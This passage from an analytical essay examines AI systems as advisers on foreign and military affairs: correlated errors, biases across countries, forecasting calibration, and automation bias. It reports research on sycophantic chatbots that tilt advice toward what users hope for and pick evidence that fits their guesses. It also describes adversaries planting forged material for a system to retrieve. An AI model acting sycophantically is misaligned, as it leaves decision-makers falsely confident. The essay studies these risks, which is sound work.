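An independent second opinion removes almost a third of the error. If the two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.8, it reduces the error by only one point. The correlation also brings the two estimates much closer together, so they seem to confirm each other even though their agreement is worth little as evidence. If the agencies estimate that 70% of brigades are ready and the model's estimate is 75%, a minister will probably feel reassured, although both estimates may rely on the same mistaken report.

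Consulting more models does not solve this. If n sources each have error variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. When ρ is 0.8, averaging even a thousand sources leaves an error of about 17.9 points, which is larger than the error from averaging two independent sources.

The gain also depends on the AI system's accuracy. If the system's typical error is 40 points and the agencies' is 20, a plain average of the two has an error of about 22 even when their errors are independent, so the leader would do better to use the agencies' estimate alone. Giving the AI system one fifth of the weight would reduce the error to about 18, but a leader can choose the right weight only if somebody has measured the system's accuracy. Averaging also does not remove a bias that both sources share, such as a belief that this government never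 bluffs.

No one seems to have publicly measured the correlation between AI systems and intelligence agencies. But researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, which matters to a leader who hopes to check one chatbot against another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

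Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A government that buys the two best systems may therefore get less diversity than it expects. Asking one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overrated less accurate models, because it marked their answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

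These percentages are not values of ρ, but the researchers came closer to measuring it in a separate test. They had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then compared the results with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. In the example above, this would leave an error of about 18 points. Questions about résumés are very different from questions about armies. Any mistakes in the human ratings would also count as errors by both models and raise the correlation.

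People who use models may keep more of the variety in their judgments. The forecasting experiment in *AI-augmented predictions* found no consistent evidence that an assistant made people's forecasts more alike. But those forecasters could still draw on their own knowledge, which a leader who knows little about the subject cannot do.

### Where the errors would be shared

A model given the intelligence agencies' reports is likely to repeat their errors. If an agent in a defence ministry sent a message about a mobilisation he had invented, an analyst and a model on a secret network would both have that message and would be wrong for the same reason. A model limited to public sources would avoid this error but would also lack the agencies' intercepts.

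More access can therefore make a system more accurate but less useful as a check. As an invented example, suppose that the system with secret reports has an error of 20 points, the same as the agencies, and that its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with theirs. The open-source system has an error of 30 points and a correlation of 0.2. Combining the agencies' estimate with the first system's, using the best possible weights, reduces the error to 19 points, while using the second system's instead reduces it to 18. This is why a government might want a second opinion from a system with less information.

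Errors can also spread from the model to the agency. If the CIA's AI "co-workers" draft its key judgements, and the president's chatbot runs on the same model, he will be comparing two outputs of the same model. They may look like separate sources because only the agency's text will carry its seal.

Training can also give a model leanings of its own. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) looked for these in seven models. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention in other countries, cooperation, and alliances. Many described a dispute between an "Actor A" and an "Actor B". The researchers replaced these labels with the names of different countries, producing 66,473 questions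 in all.

Each question offered two or three courses of action. In the escalation scenarios, a state could do nothing forceful, make a threat or show of force, or attack. Only the country names changed between versions of a question, so any consistent difference in the answers had to come from the names.

Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models showed some bias by country, often recommending milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain in matching situations.

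Jensen and colleagues stress that the benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show which model gave the best advice. It also tests recommendations rather than predictions. A model that advises Russia to hold back does not necessarily predict that Russia will do so, although a minister might fear that the two tendencies go together. All seven models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The method should still apply to newer systems, as should the warning that the choice of model can change the advice. A defence ministry that picked Qwen2 would have had a more warlike adviser than one that picked Claude, and neither would have known this from reading a single answer.

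Some of these leanings would make a model's errors differ from an agency's. That makes combining their estimates more accurate only if the errors are random. A model that always leans the same way is biased, and a leader who doesn't know its direction cannot correct for the bias.

The leader's own staff can deliberately bias the system. Most chatbots follow standing instructions that the operator writes and the user may never see. Staff can also choose which documents the system searches and which events trigger an alert. Curlee describes an indirect form of politicisation in which nobody orders an analyst to change a conclusion, but repeated requests, the choice of questions and control over access make the desired answer obvious. An aide could do all of this to a model in an afternoon. When Gabbard's office pressed the National Intelligence Council, the acting chair resisted and the emails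 became public. A model offers no equivalent resistance to an edited instruction, and there may be no record of the old version.

*AI in Government* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) makes a similar argument about domestic policy. The Trump administration's cost-cutting team planned to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier and Sanders write that AI in such a setting has "no hope to be an objective analyst" and acts as an agent of people with a partisan aim. Their criticism is fair when officials have chosen the result in advance. But a leader who wants to know whether an army will mobilise may sincerely want the right answer, and in that case the danger comes from what the system infers about him.

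*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models this danger mathematically. The AI adviser in the model has more information than its user and gives weight to both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it biases its advice towards what the user would like to be true. A naive user mistakes the bias for information, while a sophisticated user allows for it but still learns less because the advice depends less on the facts.

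One surprising result in the paper is that the tilt matters most when a user's wishes and beliefs differ. By this reasoning, a president who hopes for a short war but expects a long one would be at greater risk than one who both hopes for and expects a short war. The paper is theoretical, so experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, are needed to show how far real systems behave this way. The result does suggest a test in which staff change the stated wishes and the stated beliefs separately, keep the question the same, and see how much the answers change.

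The model's supplier has a different kind of influence. It chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward and can replace the model from one week to the next. If a minister asks about mobilisation on Monday and again on Thursday, a more alarming answer might reflect new evidence or a new version of the software. Human analysts also revise their assessments, but Directive 203 requires American analysts to explain the change.

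An adversary can influence the system without access to the leader's office. Dover warns in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that even the most sophisticated systems remain "highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries". The simplest method is to publish false material where the system will search. Forged posts about troop trains could make an exercise look like a mobilisation or hide the signs of a real one. Human analysts also fall for forgeries, but a reader at the third or fourth degree of direct channel has no source officer to ask where the posts came from. The formula for two opinions is also a poor guide here, because it treats errors as accidents spread over many questions, while an adversary will save the deception for the question that matters.

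### Autocrats and yes-men

Dictators have the most obvious need for an independent opinion. Their advisers may lose their jobs or their lives for bringing bad news, so dictators hear less of it. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023), a mathematical study of how information reaches a dictator, observes that a more sophisticated one would look for sources beyond his closest advisers. A chatbot looks like an ideal source because it has no career to protect and does not conspire against him.

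*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI is more likely to deepen a ruler's illusions than to correct them. Its argument starts from the fact that every government has to find out whether its policies worked. Democratic leaders learn this, however imperfectly, from elections, the press and open opposition. Autocrats have silenced these sources and rely on statistics and official reports, which their subordinates falsify. In early 2020, for example, officials in Wuhan kept reporting no new coronavirus cases until local political meetings had ended.

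When such a ruler uses machine learning to seek the truth without the risk of free speech, the model learns from data that his own system produces, and his ideology determines what the system looks for. If the police arrest members of a disfavoured group, a model trained on arrest records will identify more of that group as dissidents. The police then make more arrests, which become new training data. In a democracy, the victims can protest and sometimes force a correction, but in an autocracy the software reproduces the officials' prejudice, and people who can see the mistake have good reason to stay silent.

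Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, concedes that the essay offered "plausibility claims". He describes the first serious test of the idea, by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Citizens had long censored themselves, so their posts were a poor guide to what they believed, and a system trained on them was bad at recognising dangerous opinions.

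Adding millions of posts of the same kind made almost no difference, because their errors were correlated with those already in the data. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved accuracy significantly because that source had different faults.

Yang's experiment concerns censorship at home, and it predates officials' widespread use of chatbots. A ruler who asks a language model about a foreign army draws on text from many countries, much of it outside his control. But Yang warns in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda can also shape the output of AI built in democracies, since developers everywhere want more text. A prime minister who asks an American chatbot about a closed country may get an answer based partly on what that country's censors left in place.

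Others think AI will strengthen dictators. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that the wish to gather all information in one place, which handicapped authoritarian states in the twentieth century, could become their decisive advantage. Molly Roberts, speaking in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, gives a narrower reason, which she says is only a partial explanation. A government that uses machines for surveillance can rely less on people whose incentives differ from its own. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* accepts that the technology can make repression cheaper and faster in the short run, but argues that rulers must still choose which weakness to expose.

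The two sides mostly describe different faults. A model can help a ruler surrounded by yes-men by giving him analysis that doesn't pass through frightened advisers. But it cannot recover facts that fear kept out of the records. An autocrat should therefore learn more from a chatbot about a neighbour with a free press than about his own provinces. He may not even be able to learn the state of his own army if the only figures come from officers seeking promotion.

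## How accurate and well calibrated is AI analysis of world affairs?

Even if nobody has falsified the records, a leader needs to know how far to trust an AI system's reading of them. Researchers mostly test this with forecasts, because events eventually show which ones were right. In 2026, the best AI forecasting systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions whose answers would become public within a few months. Models without research tools did much worse in late 2025 and were overconfident.

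### How to score a forecast

Accuracy is the share of a system's claims that turn out to be true. Calibration is how closely that share matches the probabilities the system gave. If a model gives each of ten claims about foreign armies a 90% probability and seven turn out to be true, its accuracy is 70% and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, penalises wrong answers more heavily the more confident they are. For each claim it is:

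(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Each of the seven true claims scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three false ones scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The mean is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, which the model could have matched by answering 50% every time. Answering 70% every time would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Those answers would have contained no more information about armies, but they would have given a minister a more accurate idea of the risk.

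Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the mismatch between confidence and results. Researchers sort the claims into bins by stated probability, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin they take the gap between the average stated probability and the share of claims that came true. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more claims:

ECE = Σ (claims in the bin / all claims) × |share true − average stated probability|

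The ten claims about armies all fall in one bin, so their ECE is 0.20.

A forecaster can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still be of little use. Suppose three of ten governments fall in a year. An analyst who gave each a 30% chance of falling has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better for both). Another analyst gave 80% to the three that fell and 10% to the other seven. Her ECE is worse, at 0.13, but her Brier score is better, at 0.019. A minister would want the second analyst, because she could tell which governments were more likely to fall.

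Any score also depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. Comparisons are therefore most informative when all forecasters answer the same questions.

### The forecasting tournaments

The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions that is open to people and machines. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. In September 2026 an AI system won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems also took second place.

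With so few questions and more than a thousand entrants, luck helps decide who finishes first. But the result fit the rest of the standings: *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best models could not compete with the best people.

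Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, called FutureEval, between a team of ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") and a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros don't answer, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024, with a negative score meaning the bots did worse than the Pros.

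| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The scale is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question where the Pros put 70% on the correct answer, the bots would score −20 if they put 57% on it and −0.26 if they put 69.8% on it.

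If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal. Metaculus warned after the spring tournament that a gap too small to be significant "should not be confused with a tie". The spring results, from 99 shared questions, were compatible with anything from a Pro lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. The best individual forecasters are still human. When Wilson ranked everyone separately in the summer, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten. In the spring they had taken nine of the top ten.

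Most leaders who consult an AI system will not use anything like the bot team. The spring winner among the bots, GreeneiBot2, runs several research tools in parallel and combines repeated forecasts, according to its maker. Metaculus's own bots are simpler and closer to what an aide might set up. Each gives one commercial model a news summary and a fixed prompt, which includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. None of them reached the top ten in the spring. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one such bot, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd in the spring Metaculus Cup. Only 54 forecasters in that contest answered more than three quarters of the questions, so the bot ranked below the middle of the regular participants.

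The software around the model therefore matters a good deal. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that this software makes a much larger difference once everybody uses a leading model. But the gap between specialised and general systems may not last. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, Alexander (2026) put ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasters and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

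A second test, ForecastBench, points the same way, but its critics have a good case. It compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those. It admits that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

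Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters are given that price. Dominus calculated in *The Copier Line* (2026) that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given. None reliably beat it, although the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI came close. A forecaster can therefore score well on these questions by copying the price. There may be no market price for a question a minister asks, such as whether a neighbour's army will mobilise.

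Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It says it has not found language models to match superforecasters in its client work, though it calls the sample small. The paper also cites the Pros' large leads on Metaculus, but the two 2026 tournaments no longer show such leads. Its stronger point is that these contests use short-term questions, so they don't show whether a bot that forecasts well three months ahead would also do so five years ahead.

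### The calibration results from KalshiBench

The most detailed calibration figures are older and much less favorable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test built from questions on the American prediction market Kalshi. Five models answered 300 yes-or-no questions that the market settled in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model received the question, the rules for settling it, and an instruction to be calibrated.

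| Model | Answers right | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | 0.227 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | 0.339 |

The answer was "yes" to 40% of the questions. Someone who knew only that and forecast 40% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 beat that score by less than 6%, and the other four models did worse.

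The worst figures probably understate how well calibrated the models are. Nel asked each model for its confidence that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions. Answering "yes" every time would have been right about 40% of the time, but 65% of GPT-5.2's answers were right, so it was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had just given. A "no" with 95% confidence would then have counted as a 95% chance of "yes", which would badly inflate both its ECE and its Brier score. Some of the other models may have made the same mistake. Claude's numbers were spread across the whole range, so its ECE of 0.12 is easier to believe.

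The models were still overconfident. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 15 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Answers given with more than 90% confidence were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 28%, close to the 30% for the invented model that gave 90% to ten claims and got seven right. The confusion over the question also matters outside the test, because a minister told "No, 90%" by a chatbot may not know whether it means a 90% chance of mobilisation or a 90% chance of none.

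Progress in AI models cannot fully explain the difference between the KalshiBench and Metaculus results, because some of the same models were tested in both. GPT-5.2 had the worst calibration on KalshiBench. A few months later, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, all with the same prompt, and one that combined GPT-5.2 with a news service came third. Models have still improved, so KalshiBench is weak evidence about those released since.

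Access to news is the most likely reason for the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5's knowledge ended in April 2025, so it answered KalshiBench questions about October and November without the summer's news. A well-calibrated model would have allowed for the missing news by moving its answers towards the base rate, but most of these models did not move theirs far enough.

Combining forecasts also helped the bots on Metaculus. When one bot misses a news report or misreads a rule, the mistake may have little effect on the median of ten bots' forecasts. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually made the forecasts worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. KalshiBench scored each model separately, so it did not test combined forecasts.

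The questions also differed. On KalshiBench, 130 of the 300 questions were about sport or entertainment, and only six were categorized as "World". Claude got three of those six right. Metaculus has more questions about politics and economics, and it also includes numerical questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. In the spring, the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on the other kinds, though the samples were small.

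Comparing scores between tests is risky because the tests differ in difficulty. GPT-4.5 is older than any model in the table and is unlikely to have been a better forecaster than Claude Opus 4.5, yet its Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench was less than half of Claude Opus 4.5's on KalshiBench.

More recent evidence on calibration is mostly indirect. Metaculus's scoring heavily penalizes overconfidence, so a team of bots that kept giving 95% probabilities to events that didn't happen could not have scored as well as the Pros. The best systems must therefore be reasonably well calibrated on questions of that kind. The same inference can't be made about a general chatbot answering a minister.

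### Forecasting during the war with Iran

Few tournament questions resemble the first days of a war. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, after all the models in the study had finished training. Tests on older crises are seriously flawed because a model may have read about the outcome during training, and telling it to pretend otherwise doesn't reliably help.

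The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the strikes, and 6 March, when Iran apologised to neighbouring countries. To choose them, they reviewed news reports and spoke to five people living in the region. At each moment they gave the models only news that was already public, then asked a few of 42 questions whose answers they could later check against events. They also asked five broader questions about where the war was heading.

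The models often based their analysis on what each side had already committed, its need to deter the other and its supplies, rather than on official rhetoric. Before the first strike, some predicted escalation. The models were most reliable on economics and logistics, such as the consequences of Qatar halting energy production. They were less consistent when the answer depended on political signals, unstable leadership or the choices of several governments at once.

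One likely reason is that thousands of published articles describe how attacks on refineries affect the economy, while only a new supreme leader and a few others may know whether he means his apology. A model asked about a possible mobilisation might therefore describe the fuel and trains an army needs well, but judge poorly whether the defence minister is bluffing.

At first, the models predicted that the war would be contained quickly, but later they described a longer conflict that was becoming entrenched across the region. Analysts should change their minds when the evidence changes. But a president has to make some of the largest decisions at the start of a war, and on the first day these models would have given him the more reassuring forecast.

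The study by Li and colleagues covers about a week of one war, and the fighting was still going on when they published it on 18 March. They do not present it as a forecasting benchmark. Some events that had not happened by then might have happened later, so "not yet" was sometimes a fairer answer than "no". They saved the models' answers so others can check them once the outcome is known.

### What a good forecasting record leaves open

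Intelligence agencies often face questions that forecasting tournaments can't use because the answers aren't public. Many concern the present, such as whether a defence ministry has already issued an order, or whether the agent who reported it really has access. Saddam Hussein either had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion of Iraq or did not, but outsiders could establish which only afterwards. A model's success at predicting car deliveries or elections is therefore weak evidence that it can work out what a government is hiding.

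The tournaments also don't compare AI with analysts who have secret sources, since the Pros and the bots both work mainly from public information. An analyst who has read the agent's message and seen photographs of the barracks might easily beat either of them. The public results don't show whether a model with the same material would improve just as much or put too much weight on one dramatic report.

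On most tournament questions, also, nobody is trying to mislead the system. Few people have a reason to deceive a bot about Tesla's deliveries, for example. A system can therefore score well even if an adversary could easily fool it. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time when nobody is trying to fool it and 50% of the time when somebody is. If deception affects one question in fifty, its overall accuracy is 89.2%, only 0.8 percentage points lower than it would be with no deception.

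When events are rare, a record can be too short to reveal a large error. Suppose the true chance of a coup in each of 99 countries is 3%, and a model always says 1%. If coups in different countries are independent, there is about a one-in-five chance of seeing at most one, which would make the model look well calibrated. Even over a very long record, the error would raise the model's average Brier score by only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004. Yet a government that believed the model would prepare for only a third of the real risk. Wars between major powers are much rarer than coups, so nobody can check a model's probability for one by counting past cases.

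Good calibration in one field may not carry over to another. Alexander describes AI itself as an anomaly that forecasters keep getting wrong. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one. Forecasters could make similar errors about a war fought with new weapons, because they would have few earlier cases to learn from.

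Some of the most useful questions can never be fully answered. A minister may ask what the neighbour will do if he sends troops to the border. The forecast can be scored only if he sends them, and even then he never learns what would have happened otherwise. A correct warning can also look like a mistake if the minister acts on it and prevents the event. Metaculus, like any organiser, does not score questions that it has to cancel or cannot settle cleanly, and the messiest political situations probably produce more of those.

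About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional forecasting questions (those that begin with "if"). The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a leader about cause and effect. Governments tend to send troops to a border when a crisis is already developing, so war may well be more likely after a deployment even if the troops don't make it more likely. Forecasters can try to isolate the troops' effect by holding other conditions fixed, such as how tense relations already were. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how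 well it works.

The Institute studies this by having AI systems make predictions about *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what happens, which they can't do with real events. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the experiments may still show how much less accurate a system's causal forecasts are than its ordinary ones.

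### How human analysts compare

Human judgement is the realistic alternative to a model, and its accuracy went largely unmeasured for a long time. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed respected analysts disagreeing about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant.

*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, is one of the few large studies of how accurately working intelligence analysts forecast. Mandel and Barnes compared the probabilities in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were well calibrated and good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at making that distinction.

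When the Canadian analysts erred, they were mostly underconfident, whereas the models on KalshiBench were overconfident. The analysts' predictions came true more often than their stated probabilities implied, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. This may be because a confident mistake on such questions does an analyst the most harm. A leader who compares an analyst's cautious "likely" with a model's 90% could prefer the model simply because it sounds surer, even if the analyst has the better record.

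These results don't show that the analysts were better forecasters than today's AI systems. The analysts had secret reports, and they wrote their own forecasts as part of their work, so they could avoid subjects on which they had nothing useful to say. Tournament entrants have to answer the questions they are given or lose points to those who do. A fair comparison would give analysts and models the same questions and documents, and there seems to be no public record of one with current systems.

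The Canadian study suggests a practical use for a track record. Mandel and Barnes adjusted the analysts' probabilities to fit the analysts' past results, which removed much of the underconfidence. A government could do the same for a model. If claims the model rated 95% likely had come true only 72% of the time, staff could change 95% to 72% before a minister saw the figure. However, they would need many settled claims on similar subjects from the same version of the model, and the supplier might replace that version before they had collected enough.

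## Do people notice when an AI assessment is wrong?

People often don't notice. Editors and other agencies can catch a mistake in an ordinary assessment, but a leader who questions a model alone has to catch it himself. In one set of experiments, people who consulted a chatbot adopted its wrong answers almost three quarters of the time. Military cadets did better in a different test, so some people can resist bad advice.

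An AI assessment can mislead readers with a false claim, for example that fuel trains have reached the border when they haven't. It can also make readers surer of what they already believed by repeatedly selecting facts that fit those beliefs. Fact-checking can expose the false claim, but it won't catch a one-sided selection of true facts.

### Accepting a false claim

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and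 could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

How often people switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge.

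These figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure deference rather than error. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, and taking advice is reasonable for someone who can't do the task. A minister reading about an army he has never studied is in much the same position and has little chance of spotting bad advice.

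Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that people could solve themselves, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on the test has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven such problems, 121 of them alone and 238 with the option of consulting a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some problems correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

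Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of them would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of that influence, and it would probably be larger without the people who never opened the chatbot.

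Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to see more of the wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines as "the uncritical acceptance of AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning". Using a calculator is different, because the user hands over one chosen step and still directs the work. The participants' confidence suggests that most of them had not noticed the errors. The study doesn't support the claim in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that users rely on AI "even when they know it's wrong".

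The three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong the rest of the time. With a limit of 30 seconds per problem, the share who rejected the bad answer and found the right one fell to 6.2%. Leaders usually have more than 30 seconds, but their questions are also harder.

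Confident wording can make a false claim more persuasive. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 135 bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 in each group. Each participant saw 60 difficult geography questions, half in each of their languages, with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening expressed near certainty, participants relied on the answer about 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

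The researchers also had three models from 2024 answer exam questions. The best of them, GPT-4o, was wrong in about 15% of the answers it worded with near certainty. Multiplying its error rate by people's reliance gives the chance that a user would rely on such an answer and be misled as 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These are rough estimates because the participants never saw a full answer and the two halves of the study used different questions.

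GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but this did not make Japanese readers safer. The same people gave less weight to a hedge in Japanese than to one in English, perhaps because hedging is common in Japanese. Two allied leaders who read the same cautious assessment, one in English and the other in Japanese, could therefore disagree about how uncertain it was.

### Growing surer without learning anything

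Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied what happens when a chatbot's examples agree with what the user already thinks. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence, and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them a new example before the next round. For someone who guessed "up by two", 8-10-12 would seem to confirm the guess, while 2-8-14 would refute it.

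| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random among even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The normal chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which examples to give, and 11.8% of its participants found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have done more harm than the praise. People who saw random examples became much less confident, which was appropriate because most of them were wrong.

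A perfectly rational person could be misled in the same way. If a system picks evidence as though the user's guess were true, that evidence can't help the user judge whether the guess is true. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that beliefs averaged over many users end up where they started, but each user grows more confident in their initial guess.

The effect can be large even if the system never states a falsehood. The following example uses probabilities from a simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a neighbour's army is on an exercise. A minister thinks there is a 50% chance that it will attack, and he phrases every question around an attack. Each report has a 60% chance of pointing to an attack if one is coming, and a 40% chance if the army is only exercising. A report that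 points to an attack should therefore multiply the odds of one by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a report that points the other way should divide them by 1.5.

The minister asks 25 questions and gets one true report each time. If the system picks reports at random, about 10 will point towards an attack and 15 away from it:

odds of attack = 1.5^(10 − 15) ≈ 0.13, or a probability of about 12%

Now suppose the system looks at two reports each time and shows him the one that better fits his question. The chance that at least one of the two points towards an attack is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. He will see about 16 reports pointing towards an attack and 9 pointing away:

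odds of attack = 1.5^(16 − 9) ≈ 17, or a probability of about 94%

He was right to update on each report if he believed that the system had picked it impartially. His mistake was to believe that.

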